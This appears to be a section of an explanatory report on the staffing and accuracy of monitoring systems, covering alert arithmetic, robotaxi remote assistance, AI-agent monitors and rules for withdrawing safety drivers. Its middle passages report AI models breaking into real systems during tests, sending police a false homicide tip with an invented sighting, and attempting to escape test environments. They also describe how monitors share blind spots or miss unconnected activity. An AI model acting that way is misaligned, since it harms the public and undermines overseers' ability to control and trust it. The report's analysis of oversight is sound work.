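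In 2020, Facebook similarly tended to concentrate moderators' work on distressing material, since it reserved its limited human capacity for suicide, self-injury and child nudity. Nobody has published measurements of individual moderators' exposure before and after the current cuts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Meta offers its moderators counseling and lets them blur images or remove the color, though RMIT cites a recent Australian study that questions how well these techniques work. Limiting the graphic material each person sees in a day would address the problem more directly. In the example, the company could keep exposure at its old level with half its original staff, which is about four times as many moderators as the shorter queue alone seems to require.

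## How well do AI monitors perform, and how much human work do they create?

An AI monitor watches people or another automated system and raises alerts or blocks actions. It can check far more than any affordable staff could. But harmful events are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, and someone has to review them. A monitor also misses activity in any system its owner forgets to connect it to. The AI company Anthropic took 72 days to find a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police.

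### The arithmetic of alerts

Three numbers describe a monitor's accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful actions that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real. If the monitor checks N actions, a share p of them harmful, with recall r and false-positive rate f, then:

alerts = N × [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

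precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose a monitor checks a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It flags eight harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, a precision of about 0.8%. Reviewing every alert for five minutes takes about 84 hours a day, which requires about 15 people working 40-hour weeks. The table changes one assumption at a time.

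| Change | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Precision | Review hours a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,008 | 8 | 0.8% | 84 | 14.7 |
| False positives halved, to 0.05% | 508 | 8 | 1.6% | 42 | 7.4 |
| False positives cut to 0.01% | 108 | 8 | 7.4% | 9 | 1.6 |
| Recall raised to 90% | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 84 | 14.7 |
| Ten times as many harmful actions | 1,080 | 80 | 7.4% | 90 | 15.8 |

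Halving the false positives halves the staff needed. Catching one more harmful action a day adds only five minutes of work if the false-positive rate stays the same. But that rate usually rises, because the simplest way to catch more harmful actions is to flag actions on weaker evidence.

These staff numbers assume that alerts can wait. If someone has to answer at once, the desk needs spare people, as a remote assistance desk does. The 84 hours of work a day keep an average of 3.5 reviewers busy, but the Erlang C formula shows that eight must be on duty if no more than 5% of alerts are to wait. Covering those eight positions around the clock takes about 34 employees. With half the false positives, five people on duty and 21 employees are enough. This reduces staff by 38% instead of 50%, because a smaller desk needs proportionally more spare people.

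Reviewers also make mistakes, and they miss a larger share of real alerts when the monitor's precision is low. In the first row, a reviewer sees one real alert for every 125 false ones, or about one every ten and a half hours of work. At that rate, the idealized observer from the earlier vigilance example, who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, would recognize about 46% of real alerts. The monitor and reviewer together would stop fewer than four of the ten harmful actions.

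A second monitor that filters the first one's alerts can help with both problems. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the false alerts but also 10% of the real ones. People then receive about 57 alerts a day, seven of them real, and reviewing them takes less than one full-time job. The same observer would recognize about 80% of the real ones, so the company would stop nearly six harmful actions instead of four, even though the filter discards some real alerts. The gain would be smaller if the remaining alerts are harder to judge.

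### Cameras that watch drivers

A driver-monitoring camera tracks the driver's eyes and head and sounds a warning when the driver looks away or seems drowsy. Most alerts don't need a reviewer, because the driver hears the warning and looks up.

In *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations*, Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that warnings in the cab reduced fatigue events by about 66% compared with no feedback. When the employer also received the alerts in real time, fatigue events fell by about 95% from the same baseline.

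The extra reduction is a strong argument for keeping a person behind the camera. However, the result covers signs of fatigue, not crashes.

If Uber's 40 test cars in Tempe each drove 16 hours a day and software flagged one long glance away from the road per car per hour, supervisors would receive 640 alerts a day. Reviewing each alert for a minute would take almost 11 hours, compared with 6.4 hours to watch a random 1% of the footage. If the software forwarded only the tenth of alerts in which the driver kept looking away after the chime, the work would fall to about an hour a day. The camera would still cover every minute of driving, unlike random checks.

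### Sleeping riders

Remote staff for robotaxis also have to monitor the passengers. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door to check on him nearly an hour after the six-minute trip had ended.

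A taxi driver would shout at a sleeping passenger or shake them, but a driverless taxi's remote staff can only talk through the speakers and look through the interior cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company protocols often require the staff to call 911. Police and firefighters call these cases "sleepers". Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days, according to a commander in the local ambulance service.

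A car can easily detect that a rider hasn't left after a trip, but it is much harder to tell whether the rider is asleep, drunk or dying, and first responders have to assume the worst. If each of Austin's calls occupied a crew of four for half an hour, the calls would have taken about 200 hours of emergency workers' time. Waymo's staffing ratio doesn't include those hours. These cases also add work for remote staff, since spending ten minutes trying to wake one rider takes as long as handling 20 of the 30-second requests in the normal-day example.

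Low precision is more acceptable here than in most monitoring. If only two of the 99 riders had needed urgent treatment, 98% of the calls would have been unnecessary, but a company that stopped calling could have left two people to die. It would be better to send a roadside worker to knock on the window while the remote assistant keeps trying to reach the rider. The worker would need enough medical training to recognize an overdose, and the company would need a firm time limit for calling an ambulance if the worker is delayed.

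Riders may also object to being monitored. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from it. Few people would want a company to ignore what looks like gunfire from one of its cars, but the more kinds of behavior a company acts on, the more alerts its staff and the police must handle.

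### Monitors that watch AI agents

AI agents carry out computer tasks on their own, such as writing software or searching the web. They act too fast and too often for people to watch each step, so AI companies use other AI systems to monitor them.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that run before any human responds: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

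Layers like these can make the human work manageable even if no single layer is very precise. Suppose each of four layers passes on 95% of the harmful actions it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. A person would then see about 100 of every million harmless actions and about eight of every ten harmful ones. This is nearly the same as the 0.01% row of the table, which requires nine hours of review a day. The calculation assumes that the layers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if they all use similar models.

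Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because a monitor can't flag something it never receives:

share of harmful actions caught = share of actions monitored × recall

A monitor with 80% recall that covers 90% of the activity catches 72% of the harm.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake connected the supposedly offline tests to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did, and found three incidents. The search that selected the transcripts had missed a set from tests with internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found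 a fourth incident in it, from January.

It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

People could not have done this, because at five minutes per transcript, reading all 481 million would have taken about 20,000 people working for a year. Reading only the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed would have taken about 380 people the same time. If Claude had wrongly flagged just one in 1,000 of those, checking the 9,200 false alarms would have taken one person about 19 weeks.

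The wide search is weaker evidence of how much the monitor would miss. It found all four known incidents, but a monitor that catches only 40% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 40. Anthropic also knew what those four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, another Claude model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to police about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about the homicide and had a police tip form, which the model filled in with "I may have information regarding this case" and an invented sighting.

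Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7 or 8. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with several others, some on government websites, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. That seems fair for the tip, but Anthropic did little to bring about that outcome. If the police had taken the tip seriously, detectives could have spent ten weeks on it before anyone at the company knew about it.

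Part of the failure was in Anthropic's instructions, which barred the model from logging in, buying things or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. A rule that held every form for approval would have stopped the tip without any judgment about its content. But it would also create an alert for every form, including thousands of harmless search boxes if the company defined "form" too broadly.

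Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests. Passing those tests is a minimum requirement, because the people who built the tools already knew the cases.

### Detection delay and false stops

A monitor that searches old transcripts can find a pattern of harmful behavior, but too late to prevent the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster monitor, a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A slow human response then matters much less, because the task has already stopped.

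The drawback is that each false alarm now interrupts useful work, so a false-positive rate that is tolerable for short tasks can make a monitor unusable for long ones. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions in a session and each has a 0.1% chance of setting off the monitor, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Halving the false-positive rate lowers that chance to 39%, and cutting the rate to 0.01% lowers it to about 10%.

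OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that looks at the whole session instead of individual actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue after a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been tuning the monitor to interrupt less often.

Sending alerts to users shifts review work to them from a central monitoring team. If 1,000 employees each ran ten sessions a day and the monitor wrongly paused 2% of the sessions, reviewing the 200 pauses at five minutes each would take users almost 17 hours a day in total, but the monitoring team would not need to hire anyone. YouTube similarly relied on creators to find its software's mistakes in 2020. Users know the task better than a central reviewer does, but they also want it finished and may approve a paused action too quickly.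 Serious alerts should therefore also go to someone who has no stake in the task.

### People who review alerts

Hospitals have long dealt with alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because so many are irrelevant. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many overrides were probably right, since a doctor may know that a patient already tolerates the drug. But a reviewer who correctly dismisses 95 alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

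People can also trust software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

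Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. Reviewers who are given a finished AI investigation may be misled in the same way. A company could instead ask them for a provisional judgment on the raw evidence before showing them the AI's conclusion. That takes longer, so it makes most sense for the few alerts with serious consequences.

Adding a person to a monitor does not guarantee a better decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Similarly, in the Austin school bus case, a car correctly stopped for the bus but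 then drove past it because a remote agent gave a wrong answer.

Most of these experiments gave people AI advice on every case, whereas reviewers at an alert desk see only the cases that software selects. No reviewer could read a million actions a day, so people couldn't do this work without the software. The finding is more relevant to judging alerts after the software raises them. If the software judges a type of alert better than people do, a company gains little by having people approve each one, and should instead have them check samples and handle the types that the software gets wrong.

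### Affordable coverage and shared blind spots

The case for AI monitors is strong because they could greatly reduce the time people spend on review. Reading a million actions a day at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours of work daily. A single reviewer could handle the alerts from that many actions if the monitor's false-positive rate were low enough.

The main objection is that a monitor may misjudge the same things as the system it watches, especially if both use the same model. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review Claude's transcripts. Suppose a system takes ten harmful actions, and its monitor never recognizes two of them as harmful but catches 95% of the other eight. The monitor misses 2.4 on average. Adding a second monitor that always misses the same two reduces that only to about 2.0. Adding one that is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently reduces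 it to about 0.6. A company therefore reduces missed actions far more by adding a different kind of monitor than by adding another copy of the first.

OpenAI's activation probes are a step in that direction because they use a model's internal signals rather than what it writes. This may become more important, since Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model appears to do less of its thinking in readable text, which gives researchers less to check.

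Having people check random samples is a poor way to find shared blind spots when the harm is rare. In the example with a million actions, the monitor misses two a day. If people checked 1,000 unflagged actions at random, they would have about a 0.2% chance of including either one. For an even chance, they would have to check about 293,000 actions, which would take roughly 24,000 hours. Random samples can measure more frequent errors, such as those of a content moderation system that is wrong 2.4% of the time.

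A company has to measure recall by inserting test cases it knows are harmful. People outside the team that built the monitor should write these cases, because the team's own tests may have the same gaps as the monitor. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, argued after the police tip that AI systems need independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic found its unscanned transcripts while preparing to show them to outsiders, which supports his argument.

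## How should an operator decide when to withdraw staff?

An operator should remove a layer of staff only when it has evidence of how the system performs without them and a practical way to bring them back. A test fleet can collect enough evidence about minor crashes in a few weeks but needs years to collect enough evidence about deaths. Until then, the operator can only limit how many vehicles run without staff and make sure those vehicles stop safely by themselves.

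### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a certain kind of event, such as a crash that the police recorded. The true rate may still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If the chance of an event in any one mile is p, the chance of none in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

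(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a fleet has to drive a distance of 3 divided by the benchmark rate without an event to show that its own rate is below the benchmark.

In 2025, 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from the road safety regulator NHTSA. To show that it matches that rate, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death. Using an earlier death rate, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that 275 million miles were needed, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Showing that a fleet matches the rate of fatal crashes, rather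 than deaths, would take slightly longer, because some crashes kill more than one person.

The rate of minor crashes is much easier to test. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that human drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, the test requires 1.4 million miles, which the same 100 cars could drive in 24 days.

Requiring zero crashes is a strict test, though. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 1.4 million miles without a crash. A longer test can allow a few crashes. If it allows one, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if it allows three, it becomes 7.8. The company has to choose the distance in advance, because if it keeps driving until the car passes, it will too often approve a car that is no safer than a human driver.

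As Waymo's mileage grew, researchers could make more claims about its safety. After 7.1 million driverless miles, they could report 55% fewer police-reported crashes than a human benchmark and 80% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). At 56.7 million miles, they could compare eleven types of crash. Waymo reached 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At the 4 million miles a week it was then driving, it would have passed 273 million around the end of June. That distance is enough only if nobody has died; with two deaths, the required distance would rise to about 570 million miles.

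Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that very few companies had enough miles for statistical tests by December 2025, and that only one, Waymo, had published enough data. The researchers work for Waymo, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has also complained that most companies don't report their mileage.

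Miles driven with a safety driver aboard are evidence for withdrawing the driver only if the company adds the crashes its drivers prevented to the crash count. It can estimate these by simulating what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over.

### Software updates and new cities

The rule of three works only if the risk is the same in every mile, but a software update or a new city can change the risk. If a fleet of 100 cars drives a total of 60,000 miles a day and the company updates the software monthly, each version drives only about 1.8 million miles before it is replaced. That is enough to support a claim about minor crashes, but it is less than 1% of the mileage needed for a claim about deaths.

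Even expansion within one city can change the risk. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of driverless cars in San Francisco. The cars first operated in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, they drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate for their new mix of streets was over 30% above that average. A company that relied on its early record would have underestimated its crashes, even if its software had stayed the same.

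Evidence gathered before conditions changed still has some value, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to count part of it. An assessor states how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, and the method calculates the worst case consistent with that judgment. In an invented example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

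The method does not yet cover software updates. It would also give little support for a move from quiet suburbs to a dense city center, where an assessor has good reason to expect worse conditions.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related idea called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company limits its early deployment and expands as evidence of safe operation builds up. The rule of three gives a rough way to size each stage. After n miles without an event, its upper bound implies at most 3m/n events on average over the next m miles. A company that accepts at most 0.3 expected events per stage can therefore make the next stage a tenth as long as its event-free record. After 1.4 million event-free miles, the next stage could be 140,000 miles, or about 24 days of driving for ten driverless cars, before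 the next review.

### Nuro, Uber and Lucid in the Bay Area

A robotaxi program near San Francisco is partway through this kind of withdrawal. Nuro supplies the driving software, Lucid builds the cars, and Uber will own and operate the fleet.

| Date | Stage | People in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Road tests with manual driving | Driver |
| From December 2025 | Automated driving around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston | Safety driver |
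| From April 2026 | Rides for Uber employees | Safety driver and employees |
| Before November 2026 | Driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas | Nobody |
| From November 2026 | Driverless tests on public roads in four Bay Area cities | Nobody |
| Next | Driverless rides for Uber employees | Employees |
| Early 2027, as planned | Public launch | Paying riders |

Insurance Journal (2025) reported the manual tests, and The Next Web reported the first employee rides in *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. Most of the other dates come from Faisal's *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (2026).

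The order of the stages separates the risk of carrying passengers from the risk of removing the safety driver. Employees first rode with a safety driver who could still help them, and the cars then drove without a driver or passengers. Only the next stage combines passengers with an empty driver's seat. On the closed course, Nuro could also set up dangerous situations that might take months to occur on the road, such as pedestrians in the car's path and other road users ignoring the right of way.

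California gave Nuro its driverless permit in May 2026. According to Electrek, the permit covers two counties at speeds of up to 45 mph, by day or night. Nuro kept its drivers for another six months and then began driverless operation in only four cities, so the permit did not determine when it withdrew them. Nuro and its partners had planned to carry the public in 2026, and the delay was expensive because each extra month of keeping drivers in 100 cars around the clock means paying about 420 employees.

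GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) notes that the Houston cars still have safety operators. Nuro can therefore move experienced drivers back to the Bay Area if the empty cars do badly. Neither Faisal nor GeekRadar gives an error rate the cars had to reach, which would be the best evidence of whether Nuro removed its drivers at the right time.

Some withdrawals are much harder to reverse. In July 2026, federal regulators cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in cars without a steering wheel, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). If such a car performs badly, Zoox cannot put an ordinary safety driver in it.

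### What the law requires

The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1777, emergency line | In force since July 1, 2026 | Response time |
| California's remote-operator rules | Adopted in April 2026 | Qualifications and powers |
| California's test mileage | Adopted in April 2026 | Minimum amount of testing |
| Germany's technical supervisor | In force since 2021 | A responsible person and their powers |
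| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Outcome: effective human oversight |

None of these rules sets a staffing ratio, unlike China's earlier rule of one operator for every three cars. The European aviation standard also sets an outcome, safety equal to that of two pilots, which one-pilot cruise could not yet meet.

California's AB 1777, a 2024 law, requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds on a dedicated phone line and through a voice link in the car. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Companies must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

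The phone line needs fairly few staff. If the 31 calls that dispatchers made over five hours of the San Francisco blackout had arrived independently and taken five minutes each, two people could have answered about 91% within 30 seconds, and three could have answered about 99%. Keeping three positions filled around the clock takes 13 employees. But KQED reported that a San Francisco fire official told city supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a car even when firefighters get through to them.

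Remote drivers and assistants need training and a valid driver's license. Remote drivers must also have held a license for three years and have no negligent-driving points. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) confirms that a foreign license counts, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines can qualify. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but this limit doesn't apply to remote drivers of other vehicles.

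A company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a driver before it can test the car without one. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 29 times the human rate. The requirement can screen out an unready system, but it cannot show that a car is safe. Most of the evidence has to come from the safety case that the DMV also asks for, which is a structured argument about the hardware, software and operations.

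The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or order staff back into its cars. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. After a Pony.ai test car crashed in 2021, the DMV revoked the company's driverless permit and later let it resume testing only with a safety driver.

California has also replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures and "immobilizations", which are stops in a live lane that end only when a person retrieves or drives the car. Companies must report how long each immobilization lasted, information Waymo declined to give about its stops after the blackout. But at most about 4% of Waymo's 1,593 stops that day would have qualified, because the cars resumed driving by themselves after the others. The new data would therefore not include most delays caused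 by a shortage of remote assistants.

No federal standard covers remote assistance. On March 31, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate it.

German law requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so the supervisor does not have to watch it continuously. The statute sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

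Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. The closest it comes to setting a staffing level is for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves vehicles to separate EU approval rules.

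### Choosing between the options

One option is to require a fixed ratio of operators to cars or a set response time. An inspector can check a ratio by counting people and cars, but a company that improves its software still cannot reduce its staff, and the ratio ignores where the cars are. One operator for every 20 cars would give a fleet of 3,000 cars 150 operators, whereas the blackout example, with 1,000 cars in one city, needed 193 operators.

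A response-time standard rewards better software and still applies when many cars need help at once. It takes more work to enforce, because the regulator needs call records and has to test the desk under load. A company can also meet it with quick but useless answers. It is the better choice if the regulator measures response times during the busiest hours and also records how long cars block the road.

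**Standby staff or cars that fail safely.** Standby staff can handle problems that nobody anticipated, but covering the blackout example around the clock would take more than 800 employees. Standby staff also can't help when harm comes too quickly. The Pony.ai car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down, before a remote operator could have understood the scene.

Building cars that can pull over on their own takes engineering time and backup equipment, but the expense does not recur with every shift. However, a car may have no safe place to stop, or may fail to recognize that it has a problem. A company should therefore require that its cars can stop safely before it removes the driver, and keep enough standby staff to handle cars that are stuck but not in immediate danger.

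Safety drivers are good value while the system makes frequent errors, but each error they catch costs more as errors become rarer and drivers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a company employs 420 drivers at $60,000 each a year, and their 100 cars drive 22 million miles in that time. If the system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 80% of them, each catch costs about $14,000. If it makes one every million miles and drivers catch half, each catch costs about $2.3 million. Some of those catches would still save a life, but the company might save more lives by spending the same money on roadside crews or on making the cars stop more safely.

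Gradual withdrawal takes longer because the company has to run supervised and empty cars side by side for extra months. The comparison between them can also be misleading if the company sends the empty cars to the easiest streets. Choosing at random which cars run empty, and giving both groups the same routes, would make it fair.

### A plan for removing the drivers from 200 cars

A hypothetical company has 200 cars in one city, each driving 300 miles a day with a safety driver. It withdraws the drivers from 60 cars first, then from the other 140. All figures are assumed.

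| People on duty | All cars supervised | 60 cars empty | All 200 cars empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety drivers | 200 | 140 | 20 |
| Remote desk | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Emergency phone line | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Roadside crews | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total on duty | 230 | 170 | 50 |
| Employees, at 4.2 per position | 966 | 714 | 210 |

If each car needs 30 seconds of help once an hour, five remote operators are enough on a normal day. The other 13 operators review recordings and retest colleagues, which they can stop immediately if requests surge. In the last stage, the 20 remaining drivers test new software in 20 additional cars.

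The company empties the first 60 cars when it meets three conditions:

- The supervised fleet has driven 3.7 million miles, which takes 62 days, with no more than three errors that would have caused a police-reported crash. The upper bound is then just below the human rate of 2.1 per million.
- On a closed course, engineers have cut the connection 300 times without a car stopping in a live lane. By the rule of three, the failure rate under those conditions is below 1%.
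- In an unannounced drill, the desk has handled 60 cars that each ask for help every three minutes.

The company withdraws staff from the other 140 vehicles after 78 more days if the whole fleet has had no more than ten such errors or crashes in 8.4 million miles. A system twice as safe as human drivers would pass this second test about 73% of the time. The main drawback is that the company has to keep the same software for 140 days. If it updates sooner, it has to accept weaker evidence or start again.

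Four triggers bring staff back or take cars off the road:

- **Slow answers.** If more than 5% of requests in any ten minutes wait longer than 30 seconds, all 18 operators answer requests. If that does not clear the queue within five minutes, the company stops new trips and sends cars to the depot.
- **Too many crashes.** Drivers return after three police-reported crashes in 14 days with 60 empty cars, or six with 200. At the human crash rate, chance alone would produce these counts less than 2% of the time.
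- **A serious error.** If an empty car injures someone or passes a stopped school bus, every empty car on that software stops until engineers find the cause.
- **A change of software or district.** The 20 supervised cars try it first for two weeks. They cover only 84,000 miles, so the company also replays old scenes in simulation and limits the change to 60 empty cars at first.

In the last stage the company has only 20 drivers on duty, so putting drivers back means parking most of the fleet. The company should agree in advance to do this, because managers will be reluctant once the city depends on the service.

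The number of operators also limits the number of empty cars. In a blackout, a car that needs 30 seconds of help every three minutes takes up a sixth of an operator. With S operators ready to answer at once, the square-root rule with β = 2 gives:

maximum cars = 6 × (√(1 + S) − 1)²

If a single instruction to the fleet cuts requests by two-thirds, the 6 becomes 18.

| Operators ready at once | Maximum cars without the instruction | Maximum cars with it |
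|---|---|---|
| 18 | 67 | 203 |
| 45 | 200 | 601 |
| 70 | 330 | 992 |

With 18 operators, the company can remove the drivers from its first 60 cars even if the instruction fails. Before it removes them from all 200, it must either show in a drill that the instruction works or increase the desk to 45 operators. The limit applies to cars that one event could stop together, so the same desk could also support a similar fleet in a distant city if the two fleets are unlikely to have a surge at the same time. A fault in their shared software could still stop both fleets at once, so the company tests safe stopping before it removes any drivers.
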